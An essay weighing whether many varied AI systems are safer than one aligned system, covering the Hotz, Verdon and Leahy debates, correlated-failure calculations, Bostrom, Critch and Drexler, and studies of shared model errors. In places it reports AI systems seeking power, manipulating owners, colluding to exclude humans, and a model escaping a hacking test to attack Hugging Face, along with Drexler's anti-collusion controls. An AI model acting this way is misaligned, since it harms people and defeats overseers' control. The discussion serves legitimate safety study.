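# Are many varied AI systems safer than one aligned system?

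## What Hotz, Verdon and Leahy argued in 2023 and 2024

People who worry about advanced AI disagree about whether many different AI systems would be safer than a single one that behaves well. An AI monoculture is a world that relies on one AI system, or on several so alike that they fail in the same way. AI diversity means many AI systems that differ in design, training, goals or owner, so that they behave and fail differently. The usual worry about a monoculture is correlated failure, meaning failures that happen together more often than they would if the systems were independent. With diversity, people usually worry that every extra powerful system is one more that can go badly wrong. Both worries are about tail risk, the risk of an unlikely but extremely bad outcome, which here means human extinction or permanent tyranny.

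An AI system is aligned if it pursues what the people it serves want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a single decision-making power at the highest level of the world a singleton. It could be an AI, or a government with an AI that nobody else can match. In a multipolar world, several AI systems or their owners hold comparable power. A multipolar world can still be a monoculture. If ten rival companies all ran copies of one model, power would be divided among them, but their systems would all have the same flaws.

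The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) hosted two debates on these issues, and Connor Leahy argued for caution in both. At the time, Leahy ran Conjecture, an AI safety company. He had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, which trained language models and released them for free. In August 2023 he debated George Hotz, a programmer who became famous for bypassing the software restrictions on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3. In February 2024 he debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and who posts online as Beff Jezos. Verdon co-founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that favours fast, decentralised technological growth.

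### Hotz: spread the power out

Hotz opened by agreeing with Leahy that intelligence is very dangerous. Computers improve every year and people do not, he said, so machines will overtake us, and only a major catastrophe could reverse that. But people can still decide who gets the new power. He compared the situation to a farm where one man is clearly in charge of many chickens. The farmer also rules cows much bigger than he is, because he is cleverer. Hotz feared that governments and a few trusted companies would keep the best AI for themselves, which would make them the farmer and him a chicken. He said, "I am not afraid to live in a world among super intelligences," but he was afraid of a small group having one when he did not.

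Hotz therefore treated alignment as a political problem. He argued that Google and OpenAI do not serve his interests, but that software he runs on his own computer does, and that it could guard him against spam and machine-made propaganda. Leahy challenged him to build a language model as good as Meta's LLaMA 65B that nobody could jailbreak, meaning trick into breaking its rules. Hotz said he could not, but he called this a problem of exploitability rather than alignment, since the model would be on his side even if a clever opponent could fool it. That distinction is fair, but it weakens his case, because he also said that a weaker intelligence will never stand up to a stronger one. If so, a loyal AI protects its owner only while nobody else's AI is much stronger.

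About fifty-two minutes in, Hotz said that if superintelligent AIs all compete with one another, the result is something like present society with a higher general level of power. Any one of them may be imperfectly aligned, he said, but there are a thousand others. At first he said one has to assume that they are basically good, because if they are all bad then everyone is dead anyway. Leahy objected that AIs would not be good by default, and Hotz retreated to the weaker assumption that they need only be inconsistent, as people are. A thousand inconsistent systems would pull society in different directions, he argued, so they would never agree to "paperclip" humanity, a term from a thought experiment in which an AI with the job of making paperclips turns the whole world into them, people included. Hotz joked that if the liberals decided to paperclip people, the conservatives would come out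 very strongly against it.

Leahy found this perplexing because Hotz had agreed that the world is unstable, yet now seemed to think that more entities, fighting over more things with more energy, would make it more stable. Hotz answered that the world had become too stable for his liking, with perhaps two and a half truly sovereign countries left.

His argument also has a gap. Even if a thousand AIs could not strike a deal to kill everyone, they could each take land, energy and money for their own purposes and leave people with nothing. Leahy had described something closer to this in his opening statement, and the joke about liberals and conservatives does not address it.

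The case also depends on conditions, most of which Hotz stated himself. Power has to stay widely distributed, and he was willing to regulate for that. He borrowed the idea of a "51 percent attack" from cryptocurrency, where anyone who controls most of the computing power behind a ledger can rewrite it. He said that no organisation, and especially no single training run, should have that much of the world's compute, and that perhaps the cap should be as low as 20 percent. The proposal is surprising from someone so hostile to central authority, because enforcing such a cap requires somebody who can count the world's chips and take them from violators.

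It is also possible that nobody will have an overwhelming lead. Hotz did not believe in a hard takeoff, a sudden leap from ordinary AI to something far beyond human control. He thought someone might find an algorithm ten times better than today's but not a million times better, and running a company had taught him how long it takes to turn a discovery into a product. Leahy asked him to imagine that the two of them had found a very powerful algorithm in their basements, and that the system they trained with it started to break out. Hotz asked how it would gain power with lots of other powerful AIs opposing it. Leahy said there were no others yet, because the two of them were first. Hotz replied, "You've ruined my entire assumption," and agreed that in that case they would have a real problem.

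The argument for many AI systems also requires that defenders can withstand attacks. The offence-defence balance is whether attacking or protecting is easier when both sides have similar resources. Hotz said that cryptography favours the defender and nuclear bombs favour the attacker, and that for AI the answer is unclear, though he thought a cloud provider could keep a hostile AI out by using its own AI to verify its security. Leahy then proposed a hypothetical weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen and that would destroy the universe, with no possible defence. Hotz said that in that world we are dead no matter what, so it makes no difference to policy. Leahy thought this was backwards, because Hotz was choosing a policy only for the worlds in which defence works, and people might survive in some of the others if they coordinated well enough that nobody built the weapon. Hotz said coordination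 on that scale would take an "unbelievable degree of tyranny" and that he would rather die.

At that point the two men disagreed about more than AI. Hotz preferred some futures in which everyone dies to some in which everyone survives, and no evidence about AI systems will settle that. He did not promise safety either. He expected humanity would probably blow itself up, and said that if he had his own artificial general intelligence, he would have it build him a spaceship so he could leave. He also said he was not e/acc himself, although he had earlier called something like it one of only two reasonable positions. The other was to blow up technology and go live in the woods.

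### Verdon: fault-tolerant progress

Verdon gave a fuller theory of why many systems should be safer. He explained it to the podcaster Lex Fridman in late 2023, a few weeks before his debate with Leahy. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, he said he wanted "fault tolerant progress", an idea he took from quantum computing, his old field. Stray noise easily flips a quantum computer's bits, so engineers spread each piece of information over many physical bits. Because no single bit holds the information, it survives if one is damaged.

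He then applied this to institutions, arguing that people change and that others can corrupt them or buy them out. If a few people control many of the nodes in a system, an attacker who compromises those few controls the whole system. His example was OpenAI, where in November 2023 a handful of board members removed the chief executive and, in Verdon's view, nearly destroyed the company. He made the same point about ordinary management: if everybody in a company reports to one boss, work slows drastically when the boss goes on holiday. He thought putting an AI in charge would not solve the problem, because even an AI would struggle to combine the information from ten thousand people reporting to it. He wanted "variance", by which he meant real differences among companies, ideas, cultures and designs, and he wanted no single group to hold control.

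He told Fridman that his great fear was a cartel, in which the leading AI companies and the government grow so close that they could end up with a joint monopoly on AI and absolute power over everyone else. He argued that having some good people among today's executives would not help, because a concentrated structure attracts people who want to take it over. He called for a separation of AI and state, and he ranked this kind of concentration among the biggest existential risks, well ahead of the scenarios that worry Leahy. He distrusted safety rules for the same reason, saying that safety is the perfect cover for centralising power because one can always demand a little more of it.

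The alternative Verdon described was an "adversarial equilibrium" among AI players. It would depend mainly on open-source AI staying only slightly behind the leading companies, so that none of them could get too far ahead. He named OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Mistral as proof that competitors keep appearing. He expected the market to make AI reliable. Whoever deploys an AI should be liable for what it does, he argued, so customers will not buy systems that could get them sued, and outside auditors will start certifying the good ones. Like Hotz, he doubted that AI would take off suddenly. He did see one dangerous concentration, in hardware, that open models cannot fix. Nvidia dominates chip design, TSMC in Taiwan makes the chips, and ASML builds the lithography machines. Extropic, the company he founded, is trying to build a different kind of computer.

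Fridman disputed much of this. He said that markets contain manipulation and bad faith, and that nuclear weapons show some technologies are too hard for a hobbyist to build in a basement. He also noted that nearly all of Verdon's examples were about human organisations, and hoped that advanced AI would not fail in ways that companies don't. Verdon replied that competition had worked so far. That was true in 2023, but it is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

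The quantum comparison deserves more attention than Fridman gave it, because error correction works only if each physical bit is reliable enough to begin with, as Verdon explained later in the conversation. Below a certain threshold, adding more bits adds more errors than the correction removes. The method also protects only against local faults, not those that strike most of the bits at once. By analogy, a world of many AI systems tolerates faults only if most of them are already fairly reliable and they do not all fail together. Leahy doubts that most would be reliable, and the worry about monoculture is that they would fail together. If rival companies' models shared the same weakness, control would be decentralised, as Verdon wants, but the systems would not be fault tolerant.

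The case for distributing AI widely is older than Hotz's and Verdon's arguments. OpenAI's founders wrote when they announced it in December 2015 that AI should extend the will of individuals and that as many people as possible should share in it. Co-founder Sam Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that he expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain the few who are dangerous. The blogger Scott Alexander replied the same month, in *Should AI Be Open?*, that openness favours whoever is least careful, because a cautious team loses the head start it could have used for safety work. OpenAI later stopped publishing its strongest models, though in August 2025 it released two open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, argued in an open letter in July 2024 that if everyone has similar models,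 institutions with a lot of compute can check bad actors with less. His version needs the right side to be ahead in compute, whereas Hotz wants nobody to be far ahead. A year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years before leaving at the end of 2025 to start his own company, has argued that people need a variety of AI assistants for the same reason they need a varied press, and that good AIs would take down bad ones as the police do.

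### Leahy: nobody gets the helpful superintelligence

Leahy agreed with Hotz that AI in the hands of a sadist could be worse than extinction, and that a small group using AI to seize power was a serious danger. Hotz pictured superintelligences working for their owners and asked who the owners should be. Leahy's main objection was that the world would never reach that question, because without a solution to some very hard technical problems there would be no owners. By default, he expected superintelligences "fighting each other, working with each other and just ignoring humans". He did not claim to know whether one of them would win or whether they would settle into some balance, but he did not expect people to have a place in either outcome. He pointed out that things went badly for horses once people stopped needing them for transport.

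He gave a reason for expecting AIs to compete for power even if they don't value it for its own sake. A chess program designed to win will usually swap a pawn for a queen when it can, because a queen can do almost everything a pawn can and more. Energy, money and staying switched on are similarly useful for nearly any goal. Hotz first disputed this and then accepted it, but he argued that wanting power doesn't mean getting it. He said he wanted power himself, but other people kept thwarting him. Leahy said that a Hotz a hundred times smarter would succeed. Hotz replied that he would succeed only if he were the only one that smart.

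This exchange is probably the closest the two came to the central question, and neither won it. Hotz was right that rivals of equal strength block one another, but in his example people are blocked by other people. In the future he was defending, AIs would do the blocking, and humans would be bystanders hoping that the balance suited them. When Leahy asked why a power-seeking AI would not manipulate its owner, Hotz admitted that he could not stop it and said he would treat it as a friend and hope for the best.

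Leahy's other objections concerned the years before any superintelligence. He said that a cap on shares of compute makes sense only if everyone has equally good software and defence can match attack. He thought that more than a hundred actors already had enough compute to "break the world" if they had the right software. By this he meant things like starting a world war or causing mass extinction. He offered no calculation for the figure, so it is best treated as a guess. If he is right, though, even an equal division of compute would leave a hundred parties each able to do irreparable harm. Hotz answered that the better software should be forced into the open. Leahy replied that wide release reaches everyone, including a small minority who say outright that they want humanity to die. Hotz granted this, but pointed out that terrorists use the encrypted messenger Signal and that Signal is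 still a huge good for the world. Leahy agreed about Signal, and said that the argument then depends on the offence-defence balance.

In his exchange with Hotz, Leahy talked about chaos and instability rather than "variance", which Verdon used as a term of praise. Leahy did not ask for one aligned AI to run the world. That idea came mostly from Hotz, who said a singleton would certainly solve coordination problems, in the way that the only man with a gun can make ten others obey him. Leahy asked for a temporary limit on the compute used for AI, so that people would have a few years to understand what they were building. He also asked for better institutions, which he described as a technology that people can improve like any other. Hotz objected that waiting is not safe either, with so many nuclear weapons already pointed at everything, and Leahy agreed that a halt would not get humanity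 out of danger.

The label does have some basis, though. When Hotz pressed Leahy on what world he would like to live in, Leahy described people coordinating on a large scale to build an aligned artificial general intelligence, which would then divide resources among groups with different values. Hotz next described a novel in which a single AI gives people whatever they want unless it harms others, and asked if that would be a good world. Leahy, who had not read the book, said "Probably." He seems to have been open to a singleton in the distant future, but his proposals for the present were about slowing down.

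Leahy kept to that line with Verdon. The second debate, MLST's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024), lasts three hours and begins with whether society should ban any technology. Later the two discussed what would follow from publishing the designs of the F-16 fighter jet, and whether attack or defence has the advantage. They spent the most time, more than half an hour, on institutions and regulation. Verdon warned against too much law and central control, and Leahy argued that markets need rules. Leahy was still chief executive of Conjecture in April 2024, when MLST released interviews from the day of the debate as *Connor Leahy* (2024). He left that post in 2026 and is now US Director of ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. In Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*, he discussed why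 an outright ban might be the safest path. Such a ban goes well beyond the temporary limit of 2023, and is even further than that limit from the single ruling AI that Hotz accused him of wanting.

### What would settle it

Apart from how much tyranny one would accept in exchange for survival, the two sides are divided on three questions. The first is whether different AI systems fail independently. Verdon's fault tolerance requires that they mostly do, and having many vendors does not guarantee it. The second is whether powerful AI systems check one another in a way that protects people, as Hotz expects, or compete and bargain without involving people, as Leahy expects. The third is whether defence can keep up when attackers have AI as good as the defenders'. Hotz based his case on the hope that it can, but said that for AI the answer was unclear.

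## When more AI systems lower the risk in theory, and when they raise it

Suppose the world relies on five AI systems, each with a 10 percent chance of going badly wrong. Whether they are safer than one depends on how many must fail to cause a catastrophe and whether they fail independently.

Suppose the five systems fail independently, each with probability 0.1. If a single failure is enough for a catastrophe, the risk is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent. If all five have to fail, the risk is 0.1⁵, or 0.001 percent. If a majority has to fail, the risk is 0.86 percent, which is the sum of the probabilities of exactly three, four and five failures. A given set of three systems fails while the other two behave with probability 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.081 percent, and there are ten such sets, so exactly three failures contribute 0.81 percent. Exactly four failures add 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9, or 0.045 percent, and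 five add 0.001 percent.

Now suppose that all five developers used the same flawed training data, which has a 5 percent chance of making all five systems fail together. If each system's total risk stays at 10 percent, its chance of failing by itself when there is no shared failure is 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or about 5.3 percent. The probability that none fails is then 0.95 × 0.9474⁵, or 0.725, so the risk that at least one fails is 27.5 percent. The risk that a majority fails is about 5.1 percent, because separate failures, calculated as before but with 5.3 percent in place of 10, add only about 0.13 percentage points to the 5 percent from the shared cause. The risk that all five fail is 5.0 percent, nearly all of it from the shared cause.

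| What causes a catastrophe | Independent failures | 5% shared cause | Systems always fail together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one failure | 41% | 27.5% | 10% |
| A majority failing | 0.86% | 5.1% | 10% |
| All five failing | 0.001% | 5.0% | 10% |

Correlation weakens redundancy, since the shared cause makes it five thousand times more likely that all five systems fail. But it also makes it less likely that at least one fails, because the failures tend to happen together. Hotz and Verdon argue as if the other systems can contain a bad one, as in the lower rows of the table. Leahy fears that the top row applies. Experiments can measure how strongly failures in real AI systems correlate, but we can't tell from that which row applies.

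Shared failures are also hard to notice. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* describes how a single unusual input can make every AI agent in a group reach the same wrong conclusion with high confidence. To the people monitoring them, this looks like several agents checking the work and agreeing.

The single system's risk need not be 10 percent either. A developer without rivals could take more time over safety, or could become careless because nobody can challenge it. If one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe, each of five independent systems would need a risk of about 2.1 percent to match a single system at 10 percent. If a majority has to fail, each could have a risk of almost 25 percent before the five became more dangerous than the single system. Even in the majority case, then, a race between developers would cancel the benefit of diversity if it made each system about two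 and a half times as risky as the single one.

### When one failure is enough

Leahy's weapon that anyone could build in a kitchen resembles an older thought experiment. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were grey, because making one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asked what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to make one. He thought the secret would have got out whatever governments did, and that extortionists, nihilists and people curious about the result would have destroyed many cities.

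Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from doing highly illegal things, and no world body can reliably solve global problems. People also have a wide range of motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. By devastation, Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He calls the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

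The danger depends on both how easy an attack is and how much destruction a single success causes. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities might survive that. If the same team could instead make a germ that kills billions after a single release, he expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion, would want to do this and could not be deterred.

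His remedy requires policing good enough to catch nearly everyone who starts preparing mass destruction. He imagines everybody wearing a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, while software scans the recordings and alerts officers to anything suspicious. This would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. The remedy also requires global governance strong enough to bind states, since a single country that refused to watch its citizens could let the germ out. He argues that both may have to exist in advance, because the warning could be as short as hours or days.

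Hotz's objection that coordination on this scale means tyranny applies fully to the freedom tag. Bostrom concedes much of the factual part. He says that such a system could help despots survive rebellion, and that building it even for emergencies risks "turnkey totalitarianism". He gives a reason in favour of surveillance and world government but doesn't claim that it outweighs those dangers. The freedom tag would therefore swap one tail risk for another, and whether that is a good trade depends on how likely a black ball is, which nobody knows.

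Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* models how many people with different values should share power after AI has transformed the world. A few powerholders might be "destroyers", any one of whom can ruin everything. If one person in a million is a destroyer, a group of 10,000 powerholders has about a 1 percent chance of including one, and a group of a million has a 63 percent chance. But a larger group is also more likely to include someone unusually good, who could trade for resources that others hardly want and use them well. With destroyers in the model, the benefits of adding people outweigh the dangers up to about 10,000 powerholders. Without destroyers, the benefits continue up to about a million. A lone ruler does badly in this model, and so does a world in which billions of people could each destroy everything. Forethought considers it rather unlikely that one actor could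 do so much damage, and the figures rest on rough guesses about how common each kind of person is.

The risk in this case depends on how many people can direct a powerful AI at something destructive, not on how many AI designs exist. A million people running copies of one open-weight model would create far more chances of misuse than five very different systems under close supervision, even though the copies would be a monoculture.

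### When AI systems check one another

The economist Robin Hanson argued for a decentralised future long before Hotz and Verdon. In 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations that firms buy and copy from one another, so no project would get far ahead of the whole economy. He later argued that people should care more about sharing a legal system with AIs than about giving them human values. In his view, AIs that trade with one another need property rights, and people who own shares or land could live off the returns after machines had taken their jobs.

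That argument is serious because it does not require the AIs to be kind. But AIs could keep a legal system among themselves and leave people out of it. European states had laws and treaties with one another while they took land from people on other continents.

K. Eric Drexler proposed a different sort of diversity in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described Comprehensive AI Services, in which very high ability comes from many specialised services. One might design a machine and another might test the design, and neither would need long-term goals of its own. In 2022 he extended this into an argument about collusion, meaning secret cooperation among AIs against their users. He said collusion is easiest for a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. Developers can reverse all of those conditions. They can train the systems differently, assign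 some to find faults in the others, and limit what information passes between them. They can also withhold a shared clock, so that the systems cannot time a joint action, and rerun an earlier copy of a system to see how it behaves under other conditions.

If any one honest critic can expose a plot, the plot succeeds only if every critic fails. This is the bottom row of the table, where diversity helps most and a shared flaw does the most damage. Drexler therefore treats copies of one model as a single source of information. Others objected that today's language models learn from much the same text, and that nobody can police every message between models on the open internet. Drexler replied that he only needed to show that some arrangements prevent collusion, since the opposing claim was that intelligent enough systems always collude.

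Drexler may be right about that, but it does little to support Hotz, because Drexler's critics and auditors work inside an arrangement that somebody designs and controls. Hotz's thousand AIs belong to different owners, and nobody decides who may talk to whom. It is also unclear how well bounded tasks keep a system within bounds. The Cognitive Revolution's *Pick Your Poison* (2026), an interview with the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, discusses an OpenAI model that broke out of a test of its hacking ability and attacked the website Hugging Face. The test environment had internet access, and nobody checked it for a week. Mowshowitz was less worried by how far the model got than by its having tried at all.

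Yudkowsky raised a more general objection in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that if twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, they would naturally cooperate with one another and leave humanity out, because people have little to offer them compared with what they can offer each other. He also expected that they could trust each other in ways people cannot, by reasoning about each other's code.

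Much of the dispute concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Hotz debated Yudkowsky in August 2023 and wrote in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* that their point of disagreement was whether superintelligent AIs could reliably cooperate when they play the game only once. Yudkowsky thought they could, and Hotz thought they could not. Hotz expected AIs to remain "inscrutable weight matrices", huge tables of numbers that nobody can reason about the way they would a formal proof, and he was glad of it.

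A mathematical result supports Yudkowsky's view. In 2014 he and several co-authors studied programs that can read each other's code before choosing whether to cooperate. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which says that if one can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", one can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each would find the proof and cooperate, making the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the statement is therefore provable, so both FairBots find the proof and cooperate. A FairBot facing a program that always defects finds no proof and defects too. Andrew Critch, a mathematician and AI researcher,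 later proved a version for programs with limited computing power.

Hotz still has a fair point despite this result, because each player has to know that the code it reads is the code its opponent really runs. That is hard to verify for neural networks on distant computers. The AIs could appoint simple programs to negotiate for them, much as companies sign contracts without reading their partners' minds, but they would then need some assurance that everyone will honour the outcome.

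But it helps him less than he thinks. Most dealings are repeated, and people routinely cooperate without mathematical proofs, through reputation, contracts and the hope of future business. AIs could do the same, and do it better. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky* also notes that AIs failing to cooperate with one another would not make them friendly to people. A war among superintelligences could be as deadly for bystanders as an alliance. Drexler's methods look worth using for systems that people still supervise. Neither side has shown what would happen with unsupervised superintelligences, but a plan that needs them to quarrel forever without harming people is a poor one to rely on.

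### When no system goes rogue and people still lose

In all of these cases, something goes wrong with an AI or somebody misuses one. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes how humanity could die out even if neither happens.

His story begins with software that helps managers make decisions. It works so well that managers hand over most of their jobs to it, and firms that refuse fall behind. Highly automated companies in mining, construction and utilities start trading mainly with each other, because they negotiate faster than people can. Soon they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Its human workers leave with generous retirement packages, goods become very cheap, and most people are pleased.

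The companies then stop using ordinary banks, which are too slow for them, and regulators lose the transaction records. The courts can't help much, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the machines are serving people or merely keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, the factories are well defended and people depend on them for basic needs. The companies keep using up farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which machines don't need, until people cannot survive.

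Critch retold the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks automating to keep up, and the ending stayed the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that reaches its result no matter who carries out each step. A harmless example is a group walking to a restaurant, which will get there whoever is in front. In the story, competition drives the process by rewarding whoever produces faster. Shutting down one company or fixing one AI would change little, because a rival would take its place.

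The five-system calculation leaves out this danger, because each company could do roughly what its owners asked and none would count as a failure. Bostrom describes a similar case in which many people each do something slightly harmful because it pays. He imagines an action that saves a person some share of their income but devastates civilisation if half the world does it. He guesses that a saving of less than 1 percent might be enough to tempt that many people.

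The alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected that Critch's companies do not sound aligned at all. An aligned company would also automate and grow, but it would pass the proceeds to its owners, and it would notice if they were running out of oxygen. He also thought that such an economy could look after people with a very small share of its resources. Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that small errors compound, since 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. He imagined a board that tells its automated chief executive to stop checking in because the meetings slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies slow down, but none dares to go first. Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but thought that ruthless companies could gain a decisive lead early on.

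Christiano's objection narrows Critch's scenario, which requires either companies that drift from their owners' wishes or owners who cannot agree on a bargain that nearly all of them want. Neither is far-fetched, though Critch does not estimate how probable the scenario is. Even if Christiano is right, there is another problem: a company that serves its shareholders perfectly owes nothing to people who own no shares.

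Critch's story is also a problem for Hotz's hope that AIs would be unable to make deals with each other, because people in the story lose when nobody can make a deal to slow down. To avoid both this outcome and the one Yudkowsky fears, in which AIs make bargains that exclude humans, a world of many AIs would need agreements that include people and that somebody can enforce.

### One power or none in charge

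A singleton could supply that enforcement. It could order every company to slow down and, as Bostrom argues, it could forbid all states to use a black-ball technology and send inspectors to check that they comply. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union lived for decades in fear of nuclear war but managed only limited disarmament, even though getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved them more than ten trillion dollars. A government above both countries could have made them give up those weapons.

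The same power could make a mistake permanent. Bostrom warns that a world government would be a "single point of failure". If a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, it might never allow the experiments that would show people a better way to live. Today people in a badly run country can look at how its neighbours live and can sometimes leave, but under a singleton they could do neither. So a 10 percent risk from a single ruling system may be worse than the same risk from one of five systems, even if the ruling system never kills anyone.

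Mowshowitz described the dilemma on The Cognitive Revolution in August 2026. With one AI in charge, people would not have to compete with more ruthless systems and could keep some decisions for themselves, even if that was inefficient, but some group would have to decide what the AI does. With many AIs, nobody would be deciding, and competition would push people to hand over more and more until people could no longer keep up. He said all of the options "sound terrifying." He also argued that even with a 95 percent chance of solving alignment, the risk of doom would be at least 5 percent and could be higher, because well-behaved AIs competing for resources could still push people aside.

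Mowshowitz thinks people tend to choose the danger they understand less. For example, someone who knows from history what concentrated power does will choose many AIs and hope that superintelligence never arrives, without noticing that this choice may rule out every way of handling it. He does not claim to have a solution, but if AI begins to automate its own development on a large scale, he wants the leading companies to slow down together, preferably under an international agreement, because nobody yet knows how to make either concentrated power or many AIs safe.

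## How differently AI systems fail in experiments

Verdon's fault tolerance works only if AI systems mostly make different mistakes. In the five-system calculation, a modest shared flaw removed most of the benefit of redundancy. Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models, with N-version programming. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. If the teams' mistakes are unrelated, then when one version is wrong, the others outvote it.

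### Programmers and employers

In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written separately fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program, without talking to the others, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. All 27 versions passed 200 trial cases. Knight and Leveson then ran them on a million random inputs, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

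Students' programs can fail together even if the students don't copy from each other. Suppose one input in ten is hard, and each program has a 50 percent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on an easy one. Each program then fails on 5 percent of inputs. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.25 percent of inputs. They actually do so on 2.5 percent, because all their failures fall on the same hard tenth. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had worked out the general form of this argument a year earlier.

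*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 produced a program that passed the 200 trial cases. On the million inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many agents made the same geometry mistake. They used the circle that passes through three points when the task called for the smallest circle that contains them, which is sometimes a different circle.

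Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program accounts for more than half of the single-program failures, and without it the average would be about 173. So voting mostly protected against that program, as Hotz would hope, and did much less about the mistake that many programs shared.

Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that sharing a system, which they called algorithmic monoculture, can do harm even if the system is the most accurate one available. In their model, employers hire from the same pool of applicants, and each can use its own judgement or an algorithm that ranks applicants more accurately. Each employer may do better by choosing the algorithm. But if they all choose it, they all misjudge the same applicants, and their hires can be worse overall than if each had used its own less accurate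 judgement.

Models trained separately can still make the same errors. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, describe a small group of well-qualified people who happen to be missing from the training data. If the group makes up one person in a thousand, a random sample of a thousand people will miss it about 37 percent of the time. Every model that learns from that sample may then reject the whole group. With five thousand people, the chance of missing the group falls to 0.7 percent. Adding models helps when errors come from chance in training, but fixing errors like this one requires more data.

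In 2022, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed measuring the harm by comparing how often every system rejects the same person with how often independent systems would. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to hiring in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using real CVs and job descriptions. They simulated up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When 20 firms each picked a language model at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere. That figure would have been 75 percent if all the firms had used the same model, and 0.3 percent if they had chosen applicants independently. Using different models therefore helped a great deal, but applicants were still rejected everywhere far more often than they would have been by independent firms. Part of that difference is harmless, since some applicants were presumably a poor fit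 and any sensible employer would have turned them down.

### Different companies, same wrong answers

Standards for checking software often require the checkers to belong to a different organisation from the developers. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that this separation no longer guarantees much, because two companies may train their AI systems on the same public text or build them on the same model.

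In tests, different AI models often give the same wrong answers. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On a second set of questions, most of which had ten options, 349 models agreed on 42 percent of their shared errors, compared with 13 percent by chance. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99 percent of their shared errors, though neither company has said that the two are related.

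Two models may choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict because some wrong answers are more plausible than others. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by using the wrong answers of 36 other models to estimate how often each pair of models should agree by chance. On average, the pairs still agreed more often than estimated.

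AI systems also tend to make similar errors when forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. Earlier research found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison is rough because the people answered different questions from the AI systems, and any surprising event makes all sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

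Voting among models achieves little if they make the same errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but the models that were wrong usually gave the same wrong answer. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Without an answer key, a vote at least protects people who might otherwise have picked a bad model.

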